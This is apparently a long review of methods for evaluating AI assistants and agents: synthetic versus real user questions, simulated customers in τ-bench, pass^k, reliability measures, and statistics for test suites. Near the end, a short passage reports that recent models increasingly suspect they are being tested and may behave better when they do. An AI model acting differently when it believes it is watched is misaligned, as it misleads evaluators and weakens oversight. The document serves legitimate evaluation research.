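Generated questions tend to be longer and more explicit than real ones and to cover the documents more evenly. Simulated customers tend to be more polite and forthcoming than people. These differences can change which system looks best and how often a system appears to succeed. Bhagat and colleagues rely on earlier research in which language models imitated people, and did not compare their questions with questions from users of a working assistant.

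### Questions from students and from a language model

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared generated questions with real ones for an assistant at Warsaw University of Technology. The assistant uses a faculty's web pages and PDF files to answer students' questions about timetables, scholarships, courses and paperwork. The researchers generated 1,851 questions from these documents with the default settings of Google's Gemini Notebook, as a developer in a hurry might. Before the assistant launched, they also surveyed 89 students, who supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

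| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different pages or files needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share needing the most popular source | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Share needing the three most popular sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions with no usable source | 0% | 49% |

Students wrote short questions such as "Session end date?" and "Timetable?", while one generated question asks what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester. The topics also differed. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones, while thesis procedures made up 1.2% of the students' questions and 6.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar was the students' most popular source but had no category of its own among the generated questions.

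For 157 of the 322 student questions, Kucia and Gawlik could not find a single page that held the answer. Some needed live data, some depended on the student's own circumstances, and others were too vague. In these cases, a good assistant would ask for details, decline to answer or refer the student to staff. The generated set couldn't test whether an assistant does this, because every question in it came from a document that answered it.

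The students' questions may be unusually short, because people put less effort into a survey question than into one they need answered. The study also covers only one faculty and one question generator. Different instructions could have produced shorter questions, but the generator would still have had no information showing that a quarter of the answerable questions would be about the calendar.

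### A slower retriever with no benefit

Kucia and Gawlik tried three retrieval set-ups and measured how often the right page was among the top five results. Two used only embeddings, stored in different databases (ChromaDB and Qdrant). The third also used keyword search. Of the students' questions, they could use only the 165 that had a source page.

| Set-up | Generated questions | Students' questions | Time per question |
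|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 seconds |
| Embeddings, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 seconds |
| Embeddings and keywords, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 seconds |

A developer who had only the generated questions would probably choose the set-up with keyword search. Keyword search works well when a question shares many words with the right page, and a long question written from that page usually does. A short question like "Timetable?" gives it only one word to match. On the students' questions, adding keyword search did not improve the results, and the set-up that used it took eight times as long as the fastest one.

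Kucia and Gawlik slightly overstate this result by calling it a reversal of the ranking. The difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is three questions out of 165, so the set-ups are effectively tied. The size of the generated set doesn't explain its higher scores. When they drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the set-up with keyword search never scored below 82.4%.

The highest score of the three set-ups, 54.5%, is no better than that of a program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages. Those five pages answer 54.5% of the students' answerable questions. The same approach would score only 23.3% on the generated questions, which are spread over many more pages. It isn't a practical alternative to a retriever, because a developer wouldn't know the five pages in advance, but it is a useful minimum for comparison.

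Test specifications selected for document coverage have the same issue. The resulting suite will resemble the generated questions more than the students' questions. This helps to find faults on rarely used pages, but it makes the average failure rate a poor guide to what most users experience.

### Which comparisons generated questions get right

A generated test could be easier than real use and still rank systems correctly. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this on four datasets. Two were public sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and two contained real questions that people had asked assistants at Pegasystems, a software company. For each dataset, they compared 94 to 100 human questions with 100 written by GPT-4o.

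The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation to measure agreement, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The first test ranked four versions of a system that differed in how much text they retrieved and whether they left out weak matches. On three common measures of answer quality, the average correlation was between 0.67 and 0.84. Four systems form six pairs, so a correlation of 0.67 means that five pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

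This was a fairly easy test, though, because retrieving more text usually improved results regardless of who wrote the questions. The generated questions did worse on a measure of whether the most relevant passages came first, with an average correlation of only 0.08.

Van Elburg and colleagues then kept the retrieval settings fixed and ranked five language models. The rankings from generated and human questions often differed, and some correlations between them were negative. One possible reason is that the human questions were vaguer and allowed more kinds of answer, so each model's style had more effect on its score. Another is that GPT-4o, one of the five models, wrote the generated questions and may have had an advantage on them.

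Van Elburg and colleagues found that generated questions are reliable for choosing retrieval settings, but they mostly changed the amount of text. Kucia and Gawlik, whose results appear to contradict this finding, changed the search method, and keyword search is sensitive to how people phrase a question. Generated questions are probably most reliable for comparing changes whose effects don't depend on how a question is worded.

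The way the test software finds documents can also favour some systems. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) warns that a system may have an advantage if its retriever is similar to the test software's. Bhagat and colleagues' software and assistants both find documents by similarity in meaning, so their tests could have this problem too.

### Why some generated questions are easier and others harder

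The systems in van Elburg and colleagues' study consistently did worse on human questions than on generated ones. Bhagat and colleagues found the opposite. The instructions for writing the questions probably explain much of the difference.

Van Elburg and colleagues gave GPT-4o one document at a time and asked for questions the document could answer. A typical question was which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009, which one good passage is enough to answer. A human-written question from the same dataset was how many state parks there are in Virginia. The answer depends on the date, since there were six in 1936 and 38 in 2016.

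Bhagat and colleagues, by contrast, prompted for indirect descriptions and for questions that drew on more than one document. One of their generated questions takes 25 words to ask about Michael Jordan without using his name, which most real users would type. The human questions in their comparison were also fairly easy.

The Warsaw students' questions are hard because they leave out information, and many of Bhagat and colleagues' because they describe things in a roundabout way. A developer could therefore make an assistant much better at understanding roundabout descriptions without improving its answers to questions that leave out information, such as "Timetable?".

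### The simulated customers of τ-bench

Simulated users can be unrealistic in what they do as well as in how they write. Much of the evidence comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

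In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

At the end of the conversation, ordinary code compares the database with the correct final state. In this task, the agent must have recorded the return of the bottle and made no other changes. Its messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent and the customer can reach this result in any way.

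The check works only if each task has exactly one permitted outcome. If an instruction didn't say how the customer wanted to pay, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different method each time, which would change the final database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues therefore ran each task, looked for ambiguities and revised the instruction until they found no more. The best agents of 2024 completed fewer than half of the tasks on average across the two businesses.

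A τ-bench task therefore contains the same elements as a specification with Given, When and Then clauses. Known faults in some tasks may affect the exact figures in later studies, but those studies gave the same tasks to both people and simulated customers.

### Replacing simulated customers with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, built on GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two versions of an agent could easily mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

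People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. On these tasks, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with the American participants. The difference was much larger at some levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 0% of the time with simulated customers and 30.8% with people. On a group of moderately difficult tasks, the rates were 60% and 39%.

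The result for the hardest tasks may partly reflect regression to the mean. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. If the agent happens to fail a task all five times, it will often do better on another attempt, whoever plays the customer. Each difficulty level also had only three tasks.

The simulated customers matched some groups of people better than others. Across the difficulty levels, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed by an average of 11.7 points from its rate with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, and by 20.3 points from its rate with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent's overall success rate was 50.6% with the first group and 39.4% with the second, a gap that was statistically significant after accounting for age, education and experience with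 AI. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the United States play customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using an agent built on GPT-5.2. They gave each simulator a score from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures:

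- four of its behaviour, covering its style, how it shared information, how it asked for clarification and how it reacted to errors
- one of how closely the agent's success rate matched the rate with people
- one of how closely its ratings of the agent matched people's ratings.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another in the same way, the score was 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored lower (59.2) than the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku (61.8).

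About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, while people used them in 15%. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave information only when the agent asked and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave all the information in full sentences and needed three.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human users. With most of the general-purpose simulators it completed more, up to 77.8%, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an "easy mode". Seshadri and colleagues found that whether simulators overstated or understated success depended on the difficulty of the task. The two results are compatible, since simulated customers also raised the average success rate in their smaller study compared with the American participants. But the studies used different agents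 and tasks, and neither provides a correction that a developer could subtract from a simulated score.

### People playing a part and real customers

People who play customers are also an imperfect standard. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The person playing the customer was responsible for 62% of the failures in the first group, and the simulated customer was responsible for 40% in the second. If a participant overlooks half of an assigned request, the conversation will fail the database check. Role-playing may make people look more error-prone than they are, because real customers, though they can be confused too, start with their own request.

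Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also often disagreed with the database check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and judged a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still be right in these cases, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. But a pass rate based on the database doesn't measure customer satisfaction.

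Real customers can also lose interest, which τ-bench's simulated customers can't do because their instructions give them a goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

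Judging by their messages, simulated versions of customers who eventually paid were almost as close to buying as the real customers, with an average difference of 0.09. Simulated versions of customers who didn't pay were 0.40 points closer to buying than the real ones. Real non-buyers expressed resistance in 25.1% of their messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. Chen also told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This reduced the average error, but mostly by making simulated buyers less keen than real ones.

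Sales conversations are an extreme case, and an airline passenger who needs an arrival time has more reason to continue. But passengers also leave when an assistant keeps asking for details they don't have. A simulated user that never gives up would eventually get the answer, and the test would count as a success.

### What follows for tests built from specifications

The annotators who rated the airline scenarios as mostly realistic were judging the situations, not the questions. A specification sets the situation and the correct behaviour but not the user's words, so testers can keep the specification and vary how the user behaves. For the time-zone scenario, one passenger could ask a complete question, another could type "DL0042 arrival?", and a third could have forgotten the flight number. If the assistant fails only with the third passenger, the developer should work on how it asks for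 missing information rather than on the time conversion.

The Given clause can also include user mistakes, such as a passenger giving the wrong booking number or asking for something that isn't in the documents. In Seshadri and colleagues' samples, the agent was responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. Tests with only cooperative users will therefore tend to reveal the assistant's own errors and miss misunderstandings between it and the user.

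Both groups of critics still see a use for synthetic tests. Kucia and Gawlik recommend generated questions for checking whether a system can find information across its whole collection, and developers can produce them before there are any users. Broad coverage matters because even the few students who asked about thesis procedures needed a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues value simulators because they are fast and repeatable and allow broad comparisons. After fixing a fault, a developer can run the same test again, which would be difficult with real passengers.

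Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for most comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. The developer can then check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Attempts to make the tests more realistic

The easiest remedy is to ask future users for questions. Kucia and Gawlik advise collecting 50 to 100 before launch and comparing their subjects, length and sources with those of the generated ones. A sample this size can show that students write questions as short as "Timetable?", but it is too small to measure performance precisely. If half of 100 questions had no source page, a retrieval score of about 55% on the other 50 would have a margin of error of 14 points.

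DataMorgana, the question generator that lets testers set the proportions of different question types, also lets them request more realistic wording. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a DataMorgana test set that included search-style queries and questions with varying amounts of bad spelling and grammar. But Kucia and Gawlik point out that the proportions still depend on what the tester expects users to ask.

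Simulated users are harder to improve with instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

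Seshadri and colleagues had similarly mixed results. Asking the simulator to be less polite moved the agent's success rates closer to those with speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those with speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and location improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the same approach made the match with Kenyan participants 8.6 points worse.

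Another option is to train a model on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes a project in which assistants performed substantially worse with such a model than with an ordinary simulator, and attributes the drop to the model's more realistic behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success rates when they tested four specialised models, including UserLM, but they think the models had trouble following the instructions for the role. All four also scored low for resembling people, so a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is more realistic.

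*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) uses recorded conversations to guide a simulator without retraining it. The software converts a real user's messages into numbers that represent the user's style and behaviour, then turns those numbers into written instructions for a language model. Kantharuban and Mueller tested this on 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the agent's success rate was 61%.

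With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator, the method reduced the error in the agent's success rate from 21 points to 12. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the error stayed at about 9 points, and with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 21 to 35. Several rival methods made the simulated users sound more human than a plain simulator did, but matched the real success rate less closely.

In a similar case from Zhou and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the least humanlike simulators, with an overall score of 60.3. Yet the agent's success rates with this simulator were as close to its rates with people as its rates with different groups of people were to one another. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore recommend checking directly whether a simulator reproduces the agent's successes and failures with people.

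A team with logs of real conversations can also check where the information in a conversation comes from. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a ratio for this, where u is the share of the important information that the user supplies:

> ρ = [u_sim / (1 − u_sim)] / [u_real / (1 − u_real)]

If real passengers supply 60% of the information and simulated ones supply 75%, the odds are 1.5 and 3. The ratio ρ is then 3 / 1.5 = 2, so the simulated passengers are too forthcoming. A value near 1 would be better, but the team would still need to read some of the conversations. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that in nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench tasks, the simulated user had broken its instructions.

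## What a pass rate can establish about reliability

If an airline's assistant passes 85% of its test cases, the usefulness of that figure depends on what the airline wants to claim. Tests can easily prove that a particular failure exists. They are much weaker evidence of how often the assistant will fail real passengers, and tests alone can almost never rule out a rare disaster.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
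|---|---|
| The assistant can fail in this way | One failure that a person has checked |
| The new version is worse than the old one | The same tests and scorer for both, and a difference too large to be chance |
| The assistant fails this often in use | Realistic requests in realistic proportions, and a margin of error |
| The assistant will not fail badly | Thousands of runs without a serious failure, or controls that the assistant can't bypass |

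### Finding a failure

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a NATO conference in 1969 that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Often a developer only needs to know that a bug is present. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages. A tester who had found that answer before release would not have needed to know how often the chatbot gave it.

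A failure counts even if the question was unusually hard, or if the assistant gets it wrong only one time in ten. But a person should first confirm that the reference answer is right, that the judge model marked the reply correctly, and that a passenger might plausibly ask the question.

### Comparing two versions

To find out whether an update made the assistant worse, a team should run the same questions on both versions. Suppose the old version fails 58 of 200 questions and the new one fails 74. If the two versions had answered different questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

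If both versions answer the same questions, the team can compare them using only the questions where the result changed. Suppose both versions failed the same 50 questions, the old one alone failed another 8, and the new one alone failed another 24. If the versions were equally good, these 32 changes would probably split fairly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would happen less than 1% of the time, so the new version is almost certainly worse on this suite.

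The judge, the simulated user and the documents must stay the same, or the team can't tell which change caused the difference. The team should also check which specifications the 24 new failures come from. If 20 of them come from one specification, the update has probably broken something particular, and the calculation above overstates the evidence for a general decline.

All of this holds even if the questions are not in realistic proportions. Proportions matter when an update improves the system's behaviour in some situations and worsens it in others, because the team then has to decide which situations count for more.

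### Weighting by real use

An operational profile describes how often each kind of request occurs in real use. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, explained how to build one in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). He started with the types of customer and worked down to individual operations, giving each a probability. Testers could then spend most of their time on the operations that people used most.

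The profile can change a failure rate enormously. Bhagat and colleagues' airline assistant failed 78.6% of questions about time zones and 10% of those about baggage. If both kinds count equally, the average is 44%. If only 5% of requests are about time zones and the rest are about baggage, the expected failure rate is:

> 0.05 × 78.6% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.4%

The result is less sensitive to small errors in the profile. The rate would be 11.4% if time-zone questions made up 2% of requests, and 16.9% if they made up 10%. A rough profile is therefore much better than none. But weighting can't correct for unrealistic questions within a situation. If real passengers' questions about time zones are more direct than the generated ones, 78.6% is the wrong figure to put into the formula.

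In their review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They also insist on recording exposure, the amount of use during which the failures occurred. Their example is California's records of "disengagements", when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode during road tests. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58. But Waymo drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. A list of an assistant's known mistakes is just as misleading as those raw counts if nobody knows how many requests the assistant handled.

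Once an assistant is in use, its logs can supply the profile. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations representative of recent use of GPT-5.4 Thinking, with identifying details removed. It had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, then used software to label the replies and estimate how often the new model would produce disallowed content. This keeps the mix of requests realistic. However, the earlier turns still contain the old model's replies, so the method can't show how a whole conversation with the new model would have developed. OpenAI also warns that usage changes over time.

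Rabanser and colleagues doubt that AI agents have an operational profile, because an agent may encounter websites, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. This objection is serious for a general assistant that can browse the web, but less so for an airline's AI agent, because the airline can look at what passengers already ask its human staff.

### How much information 1,050 questions contain

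A large suite can contain much less information than its size suggests. If Bhagat and colleagues' method produces 15 usable specifications with 70 questions each, the suite has 1,050 questions. But questions from one specification tend to succeed or fail together, because they need similar documents and tools. Statisticians call this clustering, and they calculate how many independent questions would be equally informative:

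> effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of questions, m is the number per specification, and ρ is the correlation between results within a specification. If ρ is 0.1, the effective number of questions is 1,050 / 7.9, or about 133. For a failure rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from 3 to 8.5 percentage points.

Writing more questions for the same specifications hardly helps. With 140 questions each, the effective number rises only to 141, and it can never exceed 150. Doubling the number of specifications to 30 would raise it to 266.

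The right value of ρ depends on the assistant. The failure rates of the seven published model-written airline specifications give a rough estimate of about 0.26, which would make 1,050 questions equivalent to about 55 independent ones. Failure rates varied much less across the celebrity trivia scenarios, so their ρ is probably no higher than 0.02, which would make 1,050 questions equivalent to about 440 independent ones.

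This correction matters when a team wants to generalise to situations it hasn't tested. If the airline cares only about those 15 situations and knows how common each one is, the differences between them don't add to its uncertainty. The results for the seven questions in each conversation are still not independent, because one early mistake can cause several failures.

Ignoring this kind of dependence can make a team see progress that isn't there. In the road-test data that Pan and colleagues analysed, Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month. This looked like a weak improvement under the usual assumption that disengagements occur independently, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as would be expected if they did. After correcting for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. The improvements at Cruise and Pony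 AI remained clear.

### Rare failures

When a test suite finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

> f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
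| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A handy approximation for all but the shortest series is 3 divided by the number of runs.

These limits affect the release rules that Rehan proposes for TDAD, his method of building agents from tests. He recommends running each ordinary test ten times and requiring at least 90% success. For high-risk tests, such as those on private data and identity checks, he recommends 50 runs with no failures.

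An agent that leaked private data in 1% of runs would still pass the stricter rule about 60% of the time. If 10,000 passengers a month made the same kind of request, it would leak data about 100 times. The 50 runs also repeat one test with the same messages and fixed data, so they support a claim about that test only. Fifty differently worded requests would take as long and support a broader claim, but they would be less likely to catch a failure that one wording causes occasionally.

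The rule for ordinary tests can pass an agent that is too unreliable or fail one that is reliable enough. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 38% chance of passing a given test, while one that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has a 26% chance of failing it. Because an agent must pass every test, its chance of failing at least one grows with the number of tests. Rehan's customer-support agent had 47 visible tests. Even if it succeeded 99% of the time on each, it would have an 18% chance of missing the threshold on at least one.

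Rehan did not try either rule. Processing one version of a specification already takes 30 to 60 minutes, and he notes that the reruns would multiply that time.

No realistic number of tests can show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that a system meets this target, engineers would need about three billion hours without such an error.

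An airline can show more about its assistant's reliability by limiting what the assistant can do. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every consequential action through a separate check that the agent can't alter or disable. If the refund tool itself rejects any payment above a limit, the airline only has to show that this check works, which is much easier to test than whether the language model would ever approve such a payment.

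### Repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single pass may be luck. If an assistant answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the chance that eight passengers who ask it will all get a correct answer is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced a measure of this, pass^k, with their customer-service benchmark, τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If task t has success rate p_t and there are T tasks:

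> pass^k = (1/T) × Σ p_t^k

The order of these steps matters. Raising the average success rate to the power of k gives the right answer only if every task is equally difficult. Each of these three agents has an average success rate of 90%:

| Success rate on each task | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the other | 90% |

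The more the tasks vary in difficulty, the higher pass^8 is for the same average pass rate. A developer would usually prefer the last agent, because its one failing task is easy to find and the company can give that task to human staff. A passenger who is willing to ask again might prefer the first agent, which nearly always succeeds within two or three attempts. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and an agent can have a high pass@k while behaving very inconsistently.

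In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the data company Toloka measured pass^5 for 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, at 52%. If every task were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 88% per run. But the top score rises to only about 60% on Toloka's most generous scoring, so there must be many tasks that even the best model almost never completes, and inconsistency is the smaller part of the problem.

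### Measuring reliability in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from average success. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define it and arrived at four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | How far each task's success rate is from 50%, plus the similarity of the agent's actions and costs between runs |
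| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Success rate with faults, reformatted data or reworded requests, divided by its normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | How closely its stated confidence matches the outcome |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | 1 minus the share of runs that break a rule, multiplied by their average severity |

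The formula for the first part of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time should score 0. In practice, the score is slightly too high because it uses only a few runs. Over five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed at random would score 0.2 on average, because it would sometimes get the same result every time.

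Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident and fails scores only 0.19 on that task.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the rest would still have a good average.

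The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that remain after removing the faulty ones. They ran each task several times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

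In the final figures on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents' average success rates across both benchmarks ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The Princeton team concludes that reliability improved only slightly over two years of large gains in capability.

Three models show what this looked like on the airline tasks. The figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku:

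| Model | Success rate | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The two scales are hard to compare. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four runs in five but has a reliability score of 0.70, partly because consistent failure counts as consistency and partly because faults can't do much harm to an agent that was already failing. A score that high leaves little room for improvement.

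It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score each measure closed. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the success rate closed 74% of its gap to 100% and reliability closed 63% of its gap to 1, so reliability improved only somewhat less on these tasks. The difference is larger on GAIA, where Princeton HAL lists a success rate of 12.9% and a reliability of 0.69 for the least accurate agent, and 79.2% and 0.84 for the most accurate. Between those two agents, the success rate closed 76% of its gap and reliability only 48%. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

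The airline figures also come from very few runs. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the published success rates fit only three, since 79.5% is 62 out of 78 runs, or three for each of the 26 tasks. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. These differences are too small to establish any trend in consistency. The same figures imply that GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks (about 70%). If all the tasks had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded every time on only about 50%, so τ-bench is a real case in which raising the average success rate to a power would badly underestimate consistency.

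Some results for individual measures are more useful to a developer than the overall score. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was getting an amount of money wrong.

Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not always at recognising which tasks they had failed. Rabanser and colleagues measure the second ability by pairing each success with a failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, GPT-5.2 0.57 and GPT-5.5 0.72. An airline that sent low-confidence cases to its staff would therefore catch more failures with GPT-5.5 than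 with the earlier models, but would still miss many.

The measures are still changing. An early version of the paper had a mistake in the consistency formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. Readers pointed it out, and the corrected figures replace the lower ones, which some people may have quoted. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one agent design per benchmark and relied on a judge model to assess safety.

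### Changes after testing

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Pan and colleagues argue that the evidence expires when the model, the documents or the tools change. In their example, an assistant for maintenance workers retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Every component may seem to be working, and the assistant may have passed all its tests before the procedure changed.

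If the airline changes its baggage allowance, the assistant may continue to give the old one. The reference answers would also be out of date, so the suite would pass the wrong answer and fail the right one. Because each generated question comes from known documents, the team can find the tests that used the baggage policy, rewrite them and run them again. A new language model could affect any answer, so the team must rerun the whole suite. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the exact configuration with every result and retesting whatever a change affects.

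Rabanser and colleagues also advise rerunning tests at regular intervals, even when the developer has changed nothing, because databases and outside services change. The mix of requests can also shift. During a strike, cancellations might rise from 5% to 50% of requests, and an assistant that is weak on cancellations would fail far more often even if it handled each kind of request as well as before.

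Recent models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look more reliable than it is. Sometimes the test software contains clues. For example, Princeton found that file names in its GAIA tests included the benchmark's name.

### Strengthening the evidence

Microsoft tells users of ASSERT not to treat the results as "a compliance certification". It points out that generated tests have gaps and that judge models can be unreliable on subtle points of policy. A certificate would also need to cover a period of time and a range of conditions, while a test suite covers a sample of situations on one date. Four other kinds of evidence can fill some of these gaps.

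Production monitoring is the most direct way to learn the failure rate in use. The airline could have people check a random sample of real conversations every week and record how many requests the assistant handled correctly. If they found 10 failures in 100 conversations, the estimate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A random sample matters because complaints reveal only the failures that passengers notice, and a passenger who gets a believable but wrong arrival time may not notice in time. Monitoring can also measure how long the airline takes to detect and stop a serious failure, which no test before release can show.

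Trials with people are useful before there are real conversations to sample, mainly to check whether the results with simulated users are roughly right. A trial of 100 people is too small to find rare failures, since even a perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

Fault injection means making tools fail on purpose to see how the system reacts. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines it with repeated runs and altered tasks, and raises the fault level step by step. This is more informative than a single test because an assistant may cope with an occasional timeout but start inventing flight times when the database is down for several minutes.

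Rabanser and colleagues report that most of their agents handled technical faults almost perfectly but had more trouble with reworded instructions. They set the fault rate at 20% of tool calls, but the code printed in their paper retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. If the experiments followed this code, the agent received an error in only about 2% of calls. The high scores may therefore mean that the agents rarely faced a fault.

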